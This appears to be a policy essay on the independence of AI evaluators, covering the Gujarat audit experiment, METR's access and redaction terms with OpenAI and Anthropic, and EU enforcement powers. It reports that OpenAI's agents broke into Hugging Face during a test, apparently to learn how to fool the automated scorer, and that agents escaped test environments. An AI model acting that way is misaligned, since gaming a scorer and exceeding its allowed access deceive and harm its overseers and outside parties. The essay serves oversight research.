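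A passing score doesn't show how a model got its answers, so someone also has to read the transcripts. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches based on 20 SWE-bench tasks. Of these, 35 found a page linked to the task, and seven led directly to information from the solution. Only a record of an agent's own searches can show whether it used such pages, and they didn't have the records to check this for several leaderboard entries.

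Publishing transcripts of a secret test would reveal its questions. A curator can give a few outside reviewers access while the questions are in use, then publish everything after replacing the questions. By then, buyers may have relied on the scores for months, but errors found in the old questions can still be corrected in the next set.

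## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help much if the evaluator has a reason to go easy on the developer. Evolv, for instance, paid for the scanner test that it later advertised. In accounting, food safety and credit rating too, the company being examined usually picks and pays the examiner. The best evidence of how this affects the results comes from pollution audits in India.

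### Why leniency pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has failed. If the auditor reports it, the client can hire someone else next year. Other companies hear which auditors are strict and which are easy, so a lenient auditor gains clients and a strict one loses them. An auditor who cares only about money will report the failure when

$$q\,L > h\,V.$$

Here $V$ is the future profit that depends on the auditor's reputation with clients, and $h$ is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing that profit. The chance that someone exposes a false report is $q$, and $L$ is what the auditor would lose if that happened.

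In a hypothetical case, an auditor expects $200,000 in future profit from a client, and an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty therefore costs the auditor $100,000 on average. A false report has a 1% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $5 million, so lying costs $50,000 on average and is more profitable. If the chance of exposure rises to 5%, the average cost of lying rises to $250,000, and honesty becomes more profitable. A regulator could also take away the client's right to choose the auditor, which would reduce $h$ to about zero.

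Few auditors consciously make this calculation. Some psychologists argue that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Auditing can also become more lenient even if no individual auditor does, because strict auditors get less business and may leave the market. If clients want only the certificate, an auditor who skips the measurements can charge less than one who takes them.

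### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who reported to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. Despite these strict rules, the board, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800.

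Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, got a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee of about $900.
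3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the study, the researchers repeated measurements at some of these plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but in the repeat measurements, 59% did. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without looking oddly low, since nearly three-quarters of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

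Across all pollutants, the auditors had reported 84.5% of readings at these plants as within the limit, but 55.7% of the repeat readings were, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. Under the new system, the gap was 5.4 points, about 80% smaller.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an auditor's report that a reading is within the limit, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the old system, they passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, so a compliant reading was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one over the limit. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, and the ratio rose to about 7.

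Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the change didn't come from using better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is weaker than the one on false reports. It depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping those readings lowers the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution could have been due to chance.

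The share of readings within the limit hardly rose either. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

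### What the experiment can't separate

Plants got the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There is some weaker evidence on two of them:

| Part | What it changes | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The client can't replace a strict auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a pool | The fee covers the work and doesn't depend on the result | None |
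| Repeat measurements | False reports are easier to expose | Tentative. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent recheck of one of their clients. |
| Pay for accuracy | False reports cost the auditor money | Suggestive. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. |

Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the Gujarat reform to depend on each other. Auditors could simply keep the extra money from a higher fee if nobody rechecked their work, and clients would still prefer lenient auditors if rechecks weren't combined with random assignment. The Gujarat reform therefore doesn't prove that a common fund for AI evaluators would work alone.

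The blogger gulzar05 (2017), in *The plumbing of third party audits*, doubts that the whole package could work outside an experiment. In the experiment, committed research staff supervised the rechecks and the researchers raised the money for the pool, but weak government agencies struggle to manage even one layer of audits. gulzar05 would have preferred a test of a simpler design. gulzar05 also thinks the pollution board must have known that the audits were poor but had little reason to fix them as long as the court that had ordered them was satisfied.

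Later events partly support this criticism. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that supported the study, Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. It had also approved rechecks, but four years later officials were still only reading the auditors' reports. Factories now finance the system by paying the fixed fee. 3ie reports no new measurement of the auditors' accuracy, so the success of the full package is weak evidence about the version Gujarat kept.

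The researchers tentatively estimated that the full version cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warned that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### How far reputation helps

A client-paid auditor might still stay honest to protect its reputation. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper by the same team, examines this possibility using 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen of the firms reported too little pollution on average, though the shortfall was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm was off by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were accurate.

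The more accurate audit firms seemed to do better. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients were about a fifth less likely to suffer a costly penalty. Clean factories may have paid extra for a trusted auditor because the board knew which auditors were good. With only 17 firms, the difference in fees could be chance. Cleaner plants may also have chosen better auditors, although the link with penalties held after the researchers allowed for past pollution. Even if the effect is real, reputation supported only a small market for honest audits, and most other audits stayed poor. Reputation also needed a regulator who could tell good auditors from bad ones, which few buyers of AI products can do.

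Credit rating agencies face a similar pressure in a market with much larger firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. They also cite a study by Griffin and Tang that compared how two teams at a single agency judged complex debt products. The team that monitored the products was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them, so the agency evidently had people who could have rated them better. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

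In 2002, the United States created an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and fines them. In the formula, this raises the chance of exposure and the loss that follows from it. But companies still hire their own auditors, and lawmakers rejected a proposal to make them change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

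### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has largely removed the financial conflict of interest. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It is also well funded. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, it reported about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI developers, and its founder says in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete with those companies for staff.

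But developers still decide whether METR can see their unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes how this affected its pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let any of the four companies drop out silently, avoided striking comparisons between them, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships.

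METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the public report. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was accelerating, which suggests that it isn't timid. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is usually good practice, but an evaluator that depends on access may demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers can't see the claims it dropped. In the terms used for Gujarat, METR has independent funding, but its clients can still dismiss it.

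Arena earns money from companies it ranks, but its published policy doesn't disclose what they pay or which of them are customers. Arena can't easily mark a customer's answers leniently, because users cast the votes and Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data. Once it starts testing a public model, it releases the score whatever the result, so the company can't suppress a bad one. Arena does have discretion over rules such as how many private versions a company may test and how often a model appears in votes. If Arena listed its customers, outsiders could check whether those rules favour them.

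Epoch AI's *Support us*, for example, names the organisations Epoch has worked for, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. In 2026, these organisations included OpenAI, for an audit of FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind, for testing a mathematics system on the same benchmark. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets people reading either company's FrontierMath scores know about it.

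Government institutes such as Britain's AISI don't need clients' fees, but they do need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, unless a law lets them demand it. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Public funding also brings pressures. gulzar05 argues that pollution control was a marginal concern for Indian states that wanted growth and jobs. Similarly, a government trying to attract AI companies may not welcome a harsh report on one of them.

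### The allegations against Delve

Commercial certification is closest to the old system in Gujarat, because the client picks and pays the auditor. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies pass SOC 2, an audit used to show customers that their data is safe. SOC 2 doesn't test AI models, but some vendors of SOC 2 software are moving into AI. In *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, the investment research firm Sacra expects AI governance to be the next big market for Delve's rival Vanta.

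In March 2026, an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's clients published *Delve* under the name DeepDelver. The post accused the company of selling fake compliance, drawing on audit reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance, adds the allegation that the reports contained conclusions and test results before clients had submitted any evidence.

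Delve denied the claims. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve said that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. WeMoral reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties and that a class action followed. Several clients moved to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. None of this proves the allegations, since an investor or client may leave just to avoid the publicity.

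The near-identical text is weaker evidence than it sounds, because honest auditors use templates too. A shared typo proves only that someone copied the wording. Finished test results that predate the evidence would be much harder to explain, if the leaked files are authentic and correctly dated. An investigator could also check how many reports recorded a failed control, since some companies in a group of several hundred should fail at least one.

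Delve's defence also depends on how independent the auditors were. If Delve brought them a steady flow of clients, a strict auditor risked losing all of those clients at once, a much stronger pressure than losing a single factory. Customers had little chance of noticing a problem, because someone who reads one report can't see that it resembles hundreds of others. The suspicions became public through a leak, not because a customer found a bad audit. Delve's reputation suffered badly afterwards, but the threat of reputational damage works only when someone happens to see the files.

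### Changing who pays

The simplest reform is a common fund that developers would pay into and that would pay evaluators a fixed fee. METR's $71 million is about 0.1% of what Anthropic expected to raise in its share sale, so a modest levy could finance several evaluators of that size. But if contributions are voluntary, a few large developers could control the fund by threatening to leave. Manheim and colleagues argue that audits run by an industry lack credibility for similar reasons. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem, but it would require a law, and each developer could still shop for a lenient evaluator unless someone else chose the evaluator.

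A regulator could choose the evaluator at random or in rotation. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 require random assignment, according to the legal information site TaxTMI, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes it only as possible. Policy Circle also calls for pooled payment, rotation and penalties for false reports. It doubts that regulators have enough staff, since nearly one in five posts at India's central pollution board was vacant in May 2025.

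Random assignment is harder for frontier AI, because few organisations can evaluate the strongest models, and one picked at random from three may lack the right skills. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. An AI evaluator could, for example, serve a three-year term that the developer could not end early and that could not be renewed immediately.

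Under a system of licensed verifiers, the government would license private verifiers, developers would choose which one to hire, and verifiers that proved too lenient would lose their licences. This keeps competition and needs fewer officials. However, Gujarat's auditors still passed most violations even though the board could revoke their licences. The threat of losing a licence works only if someone checks verifiers' work often enough to catch leniency.

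Insurers might have better incentives. An insurer that covers the harm from an AI system loses money if it accepts a lenient evaluation, so it has a reason to pay for a strict one. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as refunds that an AI customer service agent sends to the wrong people. It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $5 million on an evaluation that society badly needs. Insurers also compete for clients, and one that demands fewer tests can win business for years before a rare loss occurs.

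Rechecks could be added to any of these schemes, and they are easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second evaluator can run the same tests on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version available. Paying for accuracy is harder for AI, because Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities, whereas many AI audits end in a judgement such as "the remaining risk is low", on which two careful evaluators may disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to predict each other's answer and leave out concerns the other might not share. A regulator could avoid this by linking pay only to results that someone else can reproduce, such as test scores and counts of failures, and paying a flat fee for the judgement.

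## What outside evaluators may see and publish

A second evaluator can check the first one's work only if the developer gives both evaluators the same model and records. Developers also set conditions on what outsiders may publish. So even an evaluator with independent funding and good tests can produce a report that readers have to take on trust.

### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What it can reveal that the rows above cannot |
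|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves for ordinary users |
| The model without its safeguards | Dangerous abilities that refusals hide |
| Written reasoning | Why a model did something, and whether it suspected a test |
| Internal data | What unreleased models can do, and how agents behave in the company's own work |
| Staff and premises | How the company produced its records, what they leave out, and how well its internal monitoring works |

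Testing a model through its public interface needs little cooperation from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without the developers' involvement. Anyone can repeat such a test, and the developer has no say over the report. But the test can start only once the model is public, and it can't easily distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that refuses to use it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a version without safeguards, which better shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its refusals.

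An agent's written reasoning can reveal motives that its actions don't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' reasoning and messages for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many news reports assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and the break-in alone would have fitted either motive.

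Some facts exist only in a company's records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out the date when a new model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and the company may never release it. An evaluator working inside the company can also ask how someone compiled a dataset, or attack the company's defences directly. METR staff spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring of agents at Anthropic, and later did so at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

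Evaluators don't always get these kinds of access in order. METR saw internal scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but didn't ask for or get a chance to try the models. Wijk and colleagues read the raw reasoning of the main model in the Hugging Face incident but couldn't ask it questions. A company that advertises "deep access" for its evaluators may therefore have withheld something basic, so readers need a full list of what the evaluators could access.

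### Rights over the text

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says there was an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. METR was free to publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

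That warning was necessary because readers can't tell why a company didn't use its veto. OpenAI may have respected the evaluator's independence, or it may have found nothing to object to. METR had concluded that Sol did not reach the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, and OpenAI had little reason to suppress that conclusion. The opposite conclusion would have been a much better test of the informal understanding.

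METR's terms have varied a lot, even within a few months:

| Subject and date | What the evaluators saw | The company's rights | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model with and without safeguards, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the report | No conclusions |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and nine researchers | Redaction of non-public information | It removed some details of how a model was trained and used, and its feedback led to edits, including to emphasis and tone |
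| Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal version of that report | Veto, and redaction of any part | Minor wording and clarifications |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data over 11 weeks, and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review but redacted nothing. Anthropic had weaker rights over the November assessment, but far more of it was redacted, probably because METR had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but they may be able to publish less of it.

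### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. That excluded what the agents had done in training since May and how they compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

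The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. But the agreement left out other questions METR had proposed, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain the incident in detail but could not determine whether a similar one would happen again.

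The investigators did get OpenAI to improve the evidence. The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to overrepresent the agents that joined the attack. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board.

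To check whether they had all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who depends on a company's selection of records could use a similar check, provided the company didn't also choose the messages.

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (a token is a bit less than a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, they would contain about a billion words, which would take one person over 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol made errors that they took some time to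 notice, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Using a rival's model would have avoided this conflict of interest but could have meant sending OpenAI's records to a competitor.

The public still learned things it would not have learned from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observes that the company's own 37-page report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't print the prompt either, but they reported its main point, which shows that the agents had broken a clear rule. Agents had to use one specified weakness and would fail if they used any other.

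### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's study of Anthropic went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

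The uncertainty is large. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The published numbers therefore fit anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR's judgement that the truth was near 2 also depended on evidence that readers can't see.

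METR could also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

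The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling of the pace. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" learns that the company is below the threshold, but not that it is very close or possibly past it. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

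This is good evidence that voluntary access can work. Anthropic let in an evaluator that then contradicted the company's public account shortly before a huge share sale. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic kept inviting METR back and gave it more access, so METR has not lost this client over its harsh findings so far.

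The main counterargument is the redactions. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

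Anthropic's reason is serious. If the hidden evidence describes how to accelerate AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But the evidence is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which alone decides what to redact. Outsiders can't tell whether a redacted passage would help a rival, embarrass the company or weaken METR's argument.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. An evaluator can also assess the redactions, as METR (2025) did for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It found them justified on balance and accurately marked. In November 2026, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

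### How much readers should have to trust

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had argued for a stricter standard about six weeks before METR published the Anthropic assessment. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should see enough of the evidence to form their own view. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, and developers can safely hire the friendly one. Companies also need to see their competitors' practices in enough detail to copy the safety methods that work.

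She considers the Hugging Face report fairly close to this ideal, although it didn't include the investigators' prompts or code. The November assessment was much further from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* starts from the opposite concern, that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. On that view, the public should rely on auditors who have seen those details, much as investors rely on accountants.

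Both approaches need evaluators with deep access, and they differ mainly over how much readers should take on trust. A second evaluator who sees the unredacted evidence could reduce how much they must take on trust without publishing any secrets, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat, but more outsiders would then hold those secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to share its training methods with five such organisations.

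*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that companies can't call just any arrangement an audit. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, led the work. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of one system. The Decoder describes it as roughly current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. At the highest level, called "treaty-grade", auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

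The Hugging Face investigation would fall well short of the highest level. The investigators couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems, and they partly relied on the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of deception but couldn't rule it out.

A level describes how closely the auditor looked, and a company could pass or fail at any level. Marketing departments will be tempted to advertise a "Level 2" system as if it were safer than a "Level 1" system. Auditors could make that harder by always printing the level, the finding and a list of what they didn't examine together.

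### Does publication change behaviour?

The classic evidence comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of the three products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

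The comparison suggests that naming companies worked, but it isn't an experiment. The first audit didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The three named companies may already have been working on improvements. And because both audits used the same photographs, the companies could have improved mainly on faces like those in the test. Still, the size and speed of the change make it hard to believe that the publicity had no effect.

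Anthropic's share-sale filings are a more recent example, but harder to interpret. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and five days later Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. But Anthropic had told investors about the acceleration a few days before METR published, and had known since August that METR was studying the question. METR's unpublished work may have influenced the filing, or Anthropic may have reached the same view from the same data.

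### Access that needs no invitation

A developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported such arrangements. A developer that is in financial trouble or has something to hide may be less willing to grant access, and its models are the ones that most need outside examination for the public's sake.

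Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, appoint independent experts to test it, and fine a provider that refuses access.

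Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice also includes a softer rule, under which developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing.

Nobody yet knows how well the Commission will use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers may not cover models at the stage when those incidents happened.

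Investigating companies because of their own disclosures will also discourage reporting if companies that report incidents are fined and those that keep quiet aren't. The Commission could reduce this problem by being lenient with companies that disclose promptly and fining concealment much more heavily. The public may still not see the evidence the Commission can obtain, because the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. A Commission report could therefore have as many gaps as METR's.

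Independent researchers have no power to demand anything from developers, and even testing a public product can get them into trouble. Developers' terms of service often forbid trying to get round a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers may avoid such work for fear of losing their accounts or being sued. They propose that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

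Under a promise like this, the developer still judges who acted in good faith, unless an independent body decides disputes or lawmakers write the protection into law. The promise also wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records. But it would protect the tests that need the least cooperation from the developer. Researchers can publish the results of these tests in full, and others can repeat them.
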